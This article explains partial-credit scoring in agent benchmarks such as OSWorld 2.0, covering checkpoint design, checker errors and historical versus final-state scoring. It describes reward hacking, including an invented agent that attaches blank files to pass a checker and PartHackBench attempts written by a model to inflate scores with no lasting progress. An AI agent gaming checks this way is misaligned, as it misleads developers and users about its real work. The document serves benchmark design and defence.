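# Detecting reward hacking and false negatives in partial-credit agent benchmarks

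## How partial-credit benchmarks score an agent

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how much work an AI system can do on a computer without help. The system being tested, called the agent, is usually a language model working in a loop. It receives a screenshot or some text, chooses an action such as a click or a typed command, then receives the result and chooses again. Many benchmarks record only a pass or a fail for each task. A partial-credit benchmark awards points for each of several conditions that make up the task, so an agent can get some points without finishing it.

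A *checkpoint* is a condition that counts toward an agent's score on a task, for example "the receipt is attached to the claim". A *checker* is the program or model that determines whether the condition holds. Checkers err by giving credit for work that nobody did and by denying credit for work that an agent did properly but in a way the designer had not foreseen. Both errors affect the scores that developers publish, and a benchmark with dozens of checkpoints per task has many places for them to occur.

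### The parts of a task

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 desktop tasks in 33 applications, represents each task as a triple (x, e, c), where x is the instruction the agent reads, e is a procedure that sets up the environment, and c is a set of machine-checkable success criteria. The environment is everything the agent can act on, which here means the desktop, its files and the open applications. In other benchmarks it also includes mailboxes, bank accounts and company websites.

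A run starts from a fresh copy of the computer. The evaluation software opens the application. It then captures the screen, sends the image to the agent, executes the action the agent returns and logs all of it, repeating this until the agent stops or reaches its step limit. The log is the *trajectory*, and the computer's contents at the end are the *final state*.

OpenComputer's checkers then run inside the same machine. They mostly don't use the screen, because many of the facts that determine success never appear in a screenshot. A checker may query the browser's debugging interface for a browser task, parse the saved file for an office document, or read the application's settings database for a changed preference.

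### From checkpoints to a score

In an invented example, an employee asks an agent to submit an expense claim for a business trip. The receipts are in the employee's email, the account codes are in a policy document, and the company has a website for claims. The task's designer writes five checkpoints and gives each a weight in points.

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Draft exists | 10 |
| Receipts attached | 20 |
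| Amounts correct | 30 |
| Account code correct | 10 |
| Claim submitted | 30 |

Let wᵢ be the weight of checkpoint i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the checker marks that checkpoint as satisfied and 0 if it does not. With n checkpoints, the *partial score* of one attempt is the weight of the satisfied checkpoints over the total weight:

partial score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

An agent that fills in the whole claim correctly but never presses "submit" gets (10 + 20 + 30 + 10) / 100, or 70%. If all the weights are equal, the formula becomes the number of passed checks divided by the total number of checks, the rule Wei and colleagues use. The benchmark's overall partial score is the average over tasks, so a task with forty checkpoints counts as much as a task with ten.

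*Binary completion* is stricter because it counts a task as complete only if every required checkpoint passes. When all checkpoints are required, this means c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ = 1. The benchmark reports the share of tasks that are complete, and the task with the unsent claim counts as incomplete.

Partial-credit benchmarks can give the same score to failures that do different amounts of harm. An agent that fills in a claim correctly but doesn't submit it loses 30 points and scores 70%. An agent that submits the claim with the wrong amounts also scores 70%, although most employers would rather find an unsent draft than a wrong claim in the payment queue. The weights measure how much of the checklist the agent satisfied, so a designer who wants the score to reflect harm as well has to set the weights accordingly.

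### Why designers added partial credit

Pass/fail scoring works well enough on short tasks. The original OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of desktop tasks, used it, and its typical task took a person about two minutes. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has tasks that take a person more than an hour. Its developers, Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, argue in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) that pass/fail is too coarse for tasks of that length because it gives the same zero to an agent that makes no meaningful progress and to one that finishes most of the work but misses a last verification step.

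In an analysis of four models, full completion ranged from 4.6% to 14.0% of tasks, while between 50.0% and 67.6% of tasks ended with only partial credit. Pass/fail scoring would have grouped these partial successes with the attempts that achieved nothing. The median score among attempts above zero was 0.44, so many of these were far from both zero and full credit.

Partial credit also detects smaller differences in performance than binary completion does. With 108 tasks, each task changes the binary completion rate by 0.93 of a percentage point. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard maintained by Snorkel AI, a data partner of the project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completes 9.3% of tasks with medium reasoning effort and 8.3% with maximum effort, a difference of one task. Its partial scores are 33.9% and 41.5%, which suggests that the extra effort produced more progress even though it didn't complete more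 tasks. However, checkpoints within a task tend to pass or fail together. For example, an agent that never finds the right receipts will probably get the amounts wrong too. Nearly 3,000 checkpoints therefore provide far less information than 3,000 independent measurements would.

### From the 2024 designs to the current ones

AgentBoard was one of two 2024 benchmarks that established partial credit for language-model agents. It reported a *progress rate*, which measured how close an agent had come to the goal. In many tasks, it calculated this rate by counting the subgoals the agent had reached. The rate kept its highest value, so an agent that achieved a subgoal and later undid it kept the credit. This is *historical scoring*, which counts a condition if it held at any moment of the attempt. The alternative is *final-state scoring*, which counts a condition only if it holds when the attempt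 ends.

TheAgentCompany placed agents in a simulated software firm and divided each task into checkpoints with point values, much like the expense claim above. It also reserved half of the score for full completion. An agent with 70 of 100 points would therefore get 35%, and only a finished task could score above 50%. The designers wanted to reward progress while keeping nearly finished tasks from scoring close to finished ones.

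Developers now report a different benchmark from these two. The 2026 benchmarks have more checkpoints, harder tasks, or both, and they differ in what they examine. OpenComputer scores the final state with an average of 6.9 equally weighted checks per task. Its strongest agent at publication, GPT-5.4, fully completed 68.3% of tasks and had an average partial score of 88.4%.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) returns to scoring the process. Dong argues that a final state gives little insight into how or why an agent failed, and that an agent that mistypes needs a different fix from one that clicks in the wrong place. The benchmark has over 300 tasks and over 2,800 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones, and language models judge whether the agent fulfilled each subgoal. More than 67,000 human annotations support the subgoals and judgments. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared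 with 83.4% on OSWorld.

### How OSWorld 2.0 scores an attempt

OSWorld 2.0 has many more checkpoints per task than either of these designs, and it scores only the final state. It has 108 tasks, 64.8% of which require at least two applications or services. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active operation, roughly 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld.

One of its tasks is also an expense claim, but it is much harder than the invented one. The agent has to follow a guideline in a PDF, operate an old-fashioned claims portal, find the right amount in messy receipts, trace orders through a mailbox and a bank website, and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives while the agent is working and changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to notice it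 and ask. A program with a limited set of facts simulates the user.

The designers need to control everything in such a task to score it. They host 31 websites themselves, including versions of email, banking and team chat, so that each attempt starts from the same records and the checkers can read what the agent left behind. A live bank website would change its layout, block automated visitors and keep a history that the designers couldn't reset.

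Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average. The checkers compare the final state with all of them, in no fixed order. Yuan and colleagues chose this so that agents could take different valid paths. In the invented claim, an agent gets the same score whether it attaches the receipts before or after it enters the amounts. The drawback is that the final state doesn't record how the agent reached it.

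Most of the checkers are ordinary programs that examine files, databases and website records. Some conditions are hard to check this way, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements or whether an email suits its context. For these, the designers use a *model judge*, a language model that answers a list of yes/no questions instead of giving an overall grade. Model judges decide 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half of the points in any task. These figures don't measure how accurate the judges are. Before release, the designers also tested each task for both kinds of checker error.

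### The published results

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the original paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. It ran with maximum reasoning effort and could send several actions at once. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Agents had up to 500 steps per task. These completion rates are far below the roughly 80% that the same generation of models scored on the first OSWorld.

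Scores have risen a lot since June. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort led Snorkel AI's leaderboard, with 44.33% binary completion and a 77.67% partial score. The leaderboard has no OSWorld 2.0 entries for the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so current models may well be able to score higher.

*Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reproduces a table from Anthropic in which Claude Fable 5.1 has a slightly higher partial score, 77.9%, and completes 41.7% of tasks. The run used a newer release of the tasks, from August, whose files differ from those of earlier releases. The model also scored zero wherever its safety restrictions interrupted the work, so the figure probably understates what it can do.

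The same model can have several scores. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort a second time, at 31.43% complete and 68.31% partial, without explaining the difference. The two entries differ by about 14 completed tasks out of 108. Anthropic's table, as Zeeb relays it, lists Opus 5 at 39.6% complete and 75.4% partial. Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, warns against comparing such rows directly because the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, OpenAI's recent figures cover only the subset of tasks that run offline, and the judge model varies. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, whereas Anthropic's runs used Claude Opus 4.8.

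The improvement since June is large, but its exact size is uncertain. All of the Opus 5 figures above are well over the top scores in the original paper, 20.6% and 54.8%. However, a difference of two or three points between rows on these leaderboards means little unless both rows use the same release, task subset and judge.

Sources also differ on which score to use as the headline number. Yuan and colleagues treat binary completion as the primary measure, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, charts it too. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score, arguing that it separates them better while completion rates are low. The same run may therefore appear as "78%" in one place and "44%" in another.

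### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

All of these figures depend on the results of individual checkers. For each checkpoint, a reviewer needs to establish both whether the agent did the work the checkpoint represents and whether the checker gave credit.

| | Checker gives credit | Checker gives no credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent did the work acceptably** | Correct credit | False negative |
| **Agent did not do the work** | False positive | Correct refusal |

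A *false positive* is a checkpoint that the checker marks as satisfied even though the agent did not do the work it required. A *false negative* is a checkpoint that the checker marks as unsatisfied even though the agent did that work acceptably.

A checker can apply its rule without any bug and still score the work wrongly, because the rule may not match what it is meant to check. For example, if the rule for "receipts attached" only requires three attached files, an agent can attach three blank PDFs and get 20 points without providing any receipts. A rule can also reject correct work. If the account code field must contain exactly "6210", an agent that picks "6210 Travel" loses 10 points, even though the claims website offers both options and the accounts department accepts either.

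Both errors can occur in one attempt. If only the receipts are missing, the agent earned 80 points, but the checkers award 90. Binary completion correctly marks the attempt as a fail, but only because the checkers rejected an account code that was correct.

The 20 points for the blank files are *unearned credit*, meaning points that an agent receives without doing the work they are supposed to measure. The term applies whether or not the agent intended this. For example, the download from the mailbox may have failed and left empty files that the agent never opened. *Reward hacking* is a narrower term for getting points by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the task. The agent would be reward hacking if it found the three-file rule and made blank files to satisfy it. The final state could be identical in both cases, so an investigator needs the trajectory to tell them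 apart.

The longer account code is an example of a *valid alternative*, a solution that meets the request but differs from the one the designer had in mind. Final-state scoring accepts some valid alternatives because it does not depend on the order of the steps. It does not help when the end result differs from the one the checker is written to accept. A task that takes a person an hour and a half and offers a choice of several applications may have many acceptable end results.

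## What makes a checkpoint a sign of real progress

In the invented expense claim, an agent can open the claims website, create an empty draft and submit it. The draft is worth 10 points and the submission 30, so the agent gets 40 of 100 points with a few clicks. An agent that finds the right receipts and attaches them to a draft, but then runs out of steps, gets only 30. This ranks the two agents in the wrong order because two checkpoints award points for states that an agent can reach without doing any of the work.

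A checkpoint is a good sign of progress when it meets five conditions:

- It is false when the task starts.
- No trivial act makes it true.
- Every acceptable solution satisfies it.
- Reaching it brings completion nearer or gives the user something they asked for.
- Its weight matches its share of the work.

### How checkpoints break these conditions

A checkpoint that is already met at the start gives every agent the same points for doing nothing. Designers can write one by accident. For example, "every amount on the claim matches a receipt" is true of a claim with no amounts. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents, keeps only the checks that fail in the initial state, so that progress starts at zero.

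Some important conditions are true at the start and need to stay true, such as "the employee's earlier claims are unchanged". Designers can't sensibly award points for these conditions, but they can make each one a *gate*, a condition that sets all or part of the score to zero when it fails. OSWorld 2.0 has separate safety checks for some of these conditions, such as whether the user's documents are intact, and Yuan and colleagues report the results apart from the task score.

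An act is trivial if an agent can perform it without understanding the task. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a benchmark of 181 professional desktop tasks, gives "the target file is open" as an example of a state worth checking. How much progress this checkpoint shows can depend on the task. If the instruction names the file, the agent only has to double-click it. If the agent has to work out which of forty files contains the right figures, opening that file is much better evidence of progress.

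In *MarrBench*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can draw what they see in an image, such as the outlines of objects. An agent could find every true outline by marking every pixel, so they reduce the credit for outlines found when many of the marked pixels are wrong. They also found that a file supplied with one task listed video frames in an order related to time, and that this order was worth 28.9 points. Designers can look for such shortcuts before release by running an agent that does nothing and by scoring near-miss states, which are correct final states with one requirement deliberately broken.

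Requiring every acceptable solution to satisfy a checkpoint rules out many steps that look sensible. For the expense claim, "the agent opened the policy document" fails because an agent might find the account code in last month's approved claim instead. In WindowsWorld, a language model drafts the checkpoints and a second step removes wording about particular actions, such as clicking a named button. People then verify that each remaining state is essential to the task and not just part of one route. Few intermediate states pass a strict version of this test, so a designer who applies it will mostly check results. Where several results are acceptable, the checker must also accept the alternatives.

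The condition covers both completion and the user's wishes because a checkpoint can satisfy one without the other. Finding the receipts in a mailbox gives the employee nothing yet, but it makes a finished claim much more likely. If the website goes offline just as the agent correctly completes the form, the agent can't submit the claim in this attempt, but the employee can still use the form later. A checkpoint can also satisfy neither part. Yuan and colleagues describe a task that asks for the shortest walking route but whose checker tests only the waypoints. A driving route through the same points would get credit, although the user couldn't walk it.

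Scoring from the computer's state misses progress that exists only in what the agent has learned. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the agent in one attempt reads a list of alarms and declares the job done, while in another it changes the wake-up time and switches off one of two unwanted alarms. The first attempt earns nothing because reading the list leaves the state unchanged. This prevents agents from collecting points by only reading information, but an agent that has spent an hour finding the right receipts also earns nothing until it uses them.

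Weights can distort a score even when every checkpoint is sound. MarrBench has 242 checkpoints, some for recognising roughly what is in an image and others for drawing it accurately to the pixel. After the main runs, Tang and colleagues reviewed the weights task by task and raised the average share of the weight given to pixel-level accuracy from 49% to 70%. All ten models were better at rough recognition, so their overall scores fell by 1.8 to 6.0 points, but their ranking didn't change. The agents had seen the old weights while they worked, so they were not aiming for the standard used in the revised scores.

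Overlapping checkpoints also change the effective weights. When Tang and colleagues damaged outputs in 66 controlled ways, 78.6% of the lost points came from the checkpoints meant to detect the damage. The rest came from other checkpoints, so an agent sometimes lost more points for one fault than its nominal weight.

### Rewriting the expense claim

"Draft exists" breaks several of the conditions. One click makes it true and earns a tenth of the score. Creating a draft also brings the agent little closer to completion, since any agent that could finish the claim could create one. A checker that looked for a record with the status "draft" would also reject a correct claim once the agent had submitted it. A better checkpoint is "the claim has the right dates and purpose for the trip", because the agent has to find those details first.

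"Claim submitted" is different because every acceptable solution requires it. But an agent can still satisfy it trivially by submitting an empty claim, which is useless to the employee and has to be withdrawn. The expense task in OSWorld 2.0 has a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues describe an attempt in which the agent reads the account-code rules, checks the bank charges and submits the report. They note that a submitted report can still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents. The rewritten checkpoint therefore gives credit for submission only when the rest of the claim is correct.

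| Checkpoint | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Draft exists | 10 | removed |
| Trip dates and purpose correct | not checked | 10 |
| Right receipts attached | 20 | 30 |
| Amounts correct | 30 | 40 |
| Account code correct | 10 | 10 |
| Claim submitted | 30 | removed |
| Submitted claim meets the other four conditions | not checked | 10 |

The new version changes the order of the attempts:

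| Attempt | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty claim, submitted | 40 | 0 |
| Right receipts attached, nothing else | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong amounts, otherwise correct, submitted | 70 | 50 |
| Correct claim, not submitted | 70 | 90 |

*γ-Scape* (2026), a test world for agents that move around and handle objects, has a general rule of this kind. Let eᵢ[k] be 1 if the test for condition i passes at observation k, and let cᵢ[k] be 1 if the condition has earned credit by then. The rule is

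cᵢ[k] = cᵢ[k−1] or (eᵢ[k] and cⱼ[k−1] for every prerequisite j).

A condition earns credit only if all its prerequisites had already earned theirs at the previous observation, so two successive steps can't both earn credit at the same observation. Purely technical transitions have zero weight. Credit is permanent under this rule, so an agent keeps credit for work it later undoes. OSWorld 2.0 scores only the final state, so its designers would have to test the prerequisites in that state, as the rewritten claim does.

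Prerequisites can penalize an agent twice for one mistake. In the new version, an agent that gets the amount wrong loses 40 points directly and another 10 because its submission no longer counts. If submission were still worth 30 points, it would lose 70. A designer can limit this by giving the dependent checkpoint a low weight or by requiring only the most important prerequisites.

An employee might also object that an unsent claim doesn't deserve 90 points, since nobody gets reimbursed for it. This objection supports setting weights by consequences instead of by work. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, does this. Leaking personal information or exceeding a fixed budget is penalized far more heavily than a cosmetic mistake, and safety checks have the largest weights, so an agent can't make up for a dangerous action by completing many routine tasks. Both approaches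 are reasonable, but a designer needs to choose whether a score of 90 means that the agent did 90% of the work or that its result is nearly as good as a finished one.

### Progress as a rising chance of finishing

Experiments could test whether reaching a checkpoint brings an agent closer to completing the task. Let V(h) be the probability that the agent completes the task if it continues from the history h (everything it has done and seen so far) with its remaining steps. The value of reaching a checkpoint is then V after reaching it minus V before.

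Suppose an agent completes an expense claim in 20 of 100 attempts from the start. If it completes 50 of 100 when the right receipts are already attached, that checkpoint has a value of 0.30, the increase in the success rate. If it still completes 20 of 100 when it begins with an empty draft, the "draft exists" checkpoint has a value of 0. An experimenter can estimate these values by restoring each intermediate state many times and letting the agent continue. With human participants, the experimenter can also measure how much working time each checkpoint saves.

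The method comes from earlier work on mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They had a language model complete the solution N times from that step and estimated the quality in two ways:

- soft estimate = number of correct final answers / N
- hard estimate = 1 if at least one final answer is correct, otherwise 0

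Wang and colleagues used N = 8. If three of the eight completions are correct, the soft estimate is 0.375 and the hard estimate is 1. They used the hard estimates to train a *process reward model*, which grades each step of a solution. Further training with this model's grades raised a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies the same idea to train agents. It accounts for the expected chance of success, called promise, and how successive steps depend on one another, called progress.

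Restarting an agent is harder than restarting a mathematical solution because the state includes files and running programs as well as text. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents that repair real software bugs. They replayed the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and discarded any trajectory whose new outputs differed from the originals in a way that mattered. In their main experiment, 70 of 94 trajectories replayed successfully. They then ran at least eight continuations from regularly spaced points, with more where the chance of success seemed to change, for an average of 331 continuations per trajectory.

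They wanted to find where failed attempts went wrong, and they compared their results with labels from four language models that were given the same trajectories. The chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps that the models labelled as the first mistake. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at five of the ten labelled steps that were tested. These results come from only 47 trajectories and concern mistakes rather than achievements, but they suggest that designers should be cautious about judging from a written trajectory which steps mattered.

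No published agent benchmark appears to use restarts to choose or weight its checkpoints. *WorldGUI* (2025) uses a similar method, starting agents from different, partly completed states of the same desktop task, but it does so to test how well they cope with unusual starting points.

Cost is one likely reason. OSWorld 2.0 tasks average 27.25 checkpoints, so eight continuations from each checkpoint would take 218 runs per task. A full attempt by Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the original paper, cost about $72, so the upper limit is around $15,800 per task and $1.7 million for the whole benchmark. Continuations from a late state would be cheaper. Eight runs also give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight runs and about 9 with 32.

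The value also depends on the agent. In a successful attempt, V ends at 1, so its rises add up to 1 − V(start). For an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time, the checkpoint values add up to only 0.05, however much work each checkpoint takes. Shen and colleagues saw both extremes with their agent, which solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. A benchmark needs the same weights for every agent, so its designers would have to choose a reference agent or average over several, and perhaps recalculate the weights as agents improve.

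Raising the chance of finishing is different from doing useful work. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of models that evaluate agents' actions, separates the two with one question about the probability of completion and another about whether the action made a useful contribution. Under the second question, earlier progress still counts if the agent later fails, and an unnecessary detour doesn't become useful because the agent later succeeds. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), which concerns decisions to restart agents, defines progress as a hidden property of the state that predicts later verified completion. Under this definition, progress can fall as well as rise and can have more than one dimension, which a single partial score can't represent.

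There is some indirect evidence that ordinary checks track progress towards completion. Ma and colleagues reran each task's checks after every turn and rewarded the agent for any increase in the share that passed. On a test set of everyday app tasks, this training raised their smallest model's completion rate to 71.5%, compared with 67.5% for the best method that rewarded only the final outcome. For their largest model, the difference was only 0.2 points. Adding the final partial score to the reward for the whole attempt didn't help consistently, so the benefit came from rewarding progress at the turn when it occurred.

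On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both sending several actions at once, had nearly identical partial scores of 49.5% and 48.9%, but they completed 13.0% and 18.2% of the tasks, a difference of about six tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute this difference to how well the models turn partial progress into finished work, though some of it may be chance. Even so, the comparison suggests that a partial score is a poor substitute for a measured completion rate.

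### How designers check their checkpoints

In practice, designers rely mostly on review. OSWorld 2.0 puts each task through three stages. First, a coding agent writes unit tests that implement the scoring rules and try them on the expected solutions. Two people then independently complete the whole task. They check that it is solvable from the instruction and the files provided, that the checkpoints capture the intended result and cover the main work, and that the weights are balanced. Finally, several frontier agents attempt the task, and the designers check the trajectories for scoring gaps and unexpected solutions. The designers revise a task after a disagreement at any stage, and remove it if it remains infeasible or ambiguous.

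One stated purpose of this process is to ensure that checkpoints represent "meaningful progress rather than shallow intermediate states". Its stages are suited to different problems. Unit tests can show that a checker follows its rule, but tests written from a poor rule for "draft exists" will still pass. The two human solutions can reveal a checkpoint that a correct solution fails. The agents' attempts are more likely to reveal trivial ways to pass a checkpoint, because agents try things that a person doing the job properly would not.

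In describing their review, Yuan and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints they changed or how often the two reviewers disagreed. They also don't define "meaningful" or "balanced". The review was more thorough than a single designer's judgment, but readers can't tell how many weak checkpoints it found or may have missed. The annotators timed each task as a whole. Timing each checkpoint as well would have directly tested whether the weights match the work each checkpoint takes.

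A more formal approach ties each checkpoint to the wording of the task. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write checklists for 87 existing tasks that had been graded only pass or fail. The model received the instruction and the official tests, but no reference solution and no agent's attempt. This keeps the checklist from favouring one known route or being adapted to a particular agent.

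Every item must include an exact quotation from the instruction and a label for how it could be verified. Of the 713 items, 82.3% correspond to an existing official test, 14.9% could have an automatic test that nobody has written yet, and 2.8% need judgment. A program checks that each quotation appears in the instruction and that each linked test exists, and it rejects items that copy test code instead of stating a requirement. All 713 items passed. A second language model then reads the log of an attempt and marks each item yes, no or "not enough evidence". The score is the share of yes marks among the items marked yes or no.

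The quotations make it likely that an item concerns something the user asked for. In the expense claim, "draft exists" would fail this requirement unless the instruction mentioned a draft. "Claim submitted" would pass, because the instruction asks the agent to submit a claim and submission is easy to test. Grounding a checkpoint in the task text therefore doesn't prevent trivial credit. It also doesn't set sensible weights, since the score counts every decided item equally.

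Qin and colleagues measured how well the scores separate passed attempts from failed ones using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen passed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The checklists reached 0.689, compared with 0.619 for a model that gave each attempt one overall grade. Even with the checklists, a failed attempt would often outrank a passed one. In one case, the log supported all nine items on the checklist, but the saved file still failed the official tests.

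*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark of ten capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer to find a hidden piece of text. DeepRed's designers turned players' published write-ups of their solutions into sequences of checkpoints, such as recovering a password, gaining access to the machine and obtaining administrator rights. The checkpoints are results, so an agent can use any tool to reach them.

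This works because each of the ten challenges has a single solution path. If every solution requires the same password, recovering it is a necessary step, and the write-up is good evidence of that. The expense claim has no fixed sequence, since an agent can fill in the form in any order and find the account code in more than one place. A checklist based on the instruction suits that kind of task better, although it can't credit necessary steps that the instruction doesn't mention. DeepRed can credit those steps because a person has already discovered and described them.

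Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a write-up may omit a step, combine several steps into one sentence or describe only one of several routes. They saw no such problems in the attempts they examined by hand, and they recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each route when a challenge has more than one. Every checkpoint counts equally towards the score, so an early one, such as identifying a service on the target machine, earns as much as gaining administrator rights. Many agents made early progress and then stalled, and the best averaged 35% of the checkpoints.

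To test whether the milestones were clear enough to apply, four people graded 60 attempts, with two people independently grading each one. Their agreement was high, at 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. But raters using the same list of milestones share its omissions, so their agreement can't show that the list contains the right steps. The restart method would have helped little at that point because no agent in the preliminary tests finished any of the ten challenges.

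## Progress that is undone, or that someone else made

A well-chosen checkpoint also needs a rule for when its condition must hold. If an agent attaches the right receipts to an expense claim and later deletes them while trying to fix something else, it keeps the points under historical scoring but loses them under final-state scoring.

### The same ending with different scores

Suppose a claim has four equally weighted conditions: the trip dates, receipts, amounts and account code must each be correct. One agent enters the dates, attaches the receipts and stops. Another satisfies all four conditions, then clears the amounts and the account code and stops.

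| Attempt | Conditions true after each change | Final-state score | Historical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops halfway | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finishes, then undoes half | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both agents leave the employee with the same half-finished claim. Historical scoring still gives full marks to the agent that undid half its work, and binary completion would count that agent's task as complete if it followed the same rule.

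This agent showed it could satisfy every condition, which may be worth measuring and is one argument for full marks. But a condition can also hold briefly by accident. An agent that clicks through every option in the account-code menu will select the right one at some point. Historical scoring gives credit for that moment, while final-state scoring gives credit only if the agent leaves the right code selected.

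Historical scoring also comes in two versions. AgentBoard's progress rate keeps the highest value reached so far, while other benchmarks give credit for every condition that was ever met. An agent that attaches the receipts, deletes them and then enters the amounts never meets more than one condition at a time. It scores 0.25 under the first version and 0.5 under the second.

Tasks that change during the attempt make historical scoring harder to defend. Ten of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* do this, for example by delivering a new email. If the email says that the hotel has refunded one night, a previously correct amount becomes wrong. An agent that ignores the email should lose the points for that amount, but it keeps them under historical scoring.

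There is little evidence on how often agents undo their own work. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) assigned a main cause to each of 102 failed attempts by GPT-5.5 at web tasks. At most one attempt failed mainly because the agent reached the required state but then spoiled it or didn't stop properly. The paper doesn't report how often the agent lost part of its progress. Each attempt was also limited to 25 actions, whereas attempts at OSWorld 2.0 tasks run to hundreds, which gives agents more chances to damage earlier work.

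Gan and colleagues also show that a benchmark can keep both numbers. They record P(t), the share of a task's subgoals that hold after step t, and the *attained progress*, the highest value of P up to that step. P(t) falls when the agent overwrites a correct entry, but attained progress does not. A benchmark could publish the final value of P as its score and use attained progress to find agents that reach a good state and then lose it.

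### How PartHackBench tests a scoring rule

A suspicious attempt may score higher than an honest one because it achieved more, in which case the scoring rule may still be sound. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) rules out this explanation by comparing only attempts that end with the same real progress.

They built a small simulated environment in which an agent creates, updates, deletes and restores records. Every successful operation goes into a log with its time, the kind of actor that performed it and the change it made. A task has between three and five conditions. For each condition j, a program called the certifier examines the final state and the log, and records two values:

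- sⱼ = 1 if the condition holds at the end, otherwise 0
- aⱼ = 1 if the condition holds at the end and the agent caused it, otherwise 0

In an honest attempt H, the agent does part of the task and stops. In an adversarial attempt A, the agent tries to get a higher score without ending any further ahead. The certifier accepts the pair only if H and A have the same sⱼ and the same aⱼ for every condition. Equal averages are not enough. For example, if both attempts satisfy the dates and receipts conditions, but the agent caused only the dates in one and only the receipts in the other, the certifier rejects the pair.

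The scoring rule under test, f, then scores both attempts without access to the certifier's results. The *inflation* is the difference:

inflation = f(A) − f(H)

Any positive inflation is credit for something other than the progress the certifier measures. In the four-condition example, inflation is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 under historical scoring and 0 under final-state scoring.

A second test checks whether the score falls when progress is undone. The experimenters take an honest attempt H and add a legal operation that makes at least one satisfied condition false, producing a *rollback* attempt R. The scoring rule detects the rollback if f(R) is lower than f(H).

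Yang and colleagues state two propositions about these tests, and both have short proofs.

**A score that depends only on the certified values has no inflation.** Suppose f is calculated only from the sⱼ and aⱼ. A matched pair has the same values throughout, so f is the same for A and H, and the difference is zero.

**A score based on peak progress can be inflated.** Suppose f is the highest value that some measure of progress reaches during an attempt. If attempt A reaches a higher peak than attempt H, then f(A) is greater than f(H). A can then undo the extra work, so f(A) can be greater even when both attempts end with the same progress.

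By the same reasoning, the rollback in the rollback test can never reduce a historical score. R contains every step of H, followed by the operation that undoes something. Its highest progress is therefore at least as high as that of H, so f(R) cannot be lower than f(H).

### What the tests found

The propositions do not establish whether an agent can construct such attempts with legal operations, or how much it would gain. Yang and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write attempts that would maximise the score under a named scoring rule, with three tries at each of 18 held-out tasks. Of the 54 attempts aimed at historical scoring, 37 followed the environment's rules. These included a matched adversary for 15 of the 18 tasks.

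The experimenters then applied several scoring methods to the same 15 pairs and to 14 rollbacks. They left the four remaining tasks out of the rollback test because those tasks had goals that changed during the attempt.

| Scoring method | Mean inflation | Pairs with inflation above 0.10 | Rollbacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.252 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 14 |
| Historical, agent's own work only | 0.252 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 14 |
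| DeepSeek model judge | 0.022 | 1 of 15 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemini model judge | 0.017 | 1 of 15 | 12 of 14 |
| Final state | 0 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 14 |

The adversarial attempts inflated their scores by an average of 0.252 (95% confidence interval 0.154 to 0.351), or about a quarter of the full score, without making lasting progress. Inflation for individual pairs ranged from 0 to 0.6. After the rollbacks, historical scores were on average 0.504 higher than the remaining progress justified.

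Some of the results in the table follow from the definitions. The final-state rule checks the same conditions as the certifier, so it must have zero inflation and detect every rollback. Historical scoring must miss every rollback. Yang and colleagues describe these results as checks on the method. Only the number of matched adversaries, the size of the historical inflation and the results for the model judges could have turned out differently.

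The size of the inflation also depends on how much the honest attempts had achieved. An honest attempt that ends at 0.75, for example, leaves room for a gain of at most 0.25. In all five pairs without inflation, and in the three tasks without a matched adversary, the honest attempt had satisfied at least three fifths of the conditions. A different choice of honest attempts could therefore have changed the average considerably.

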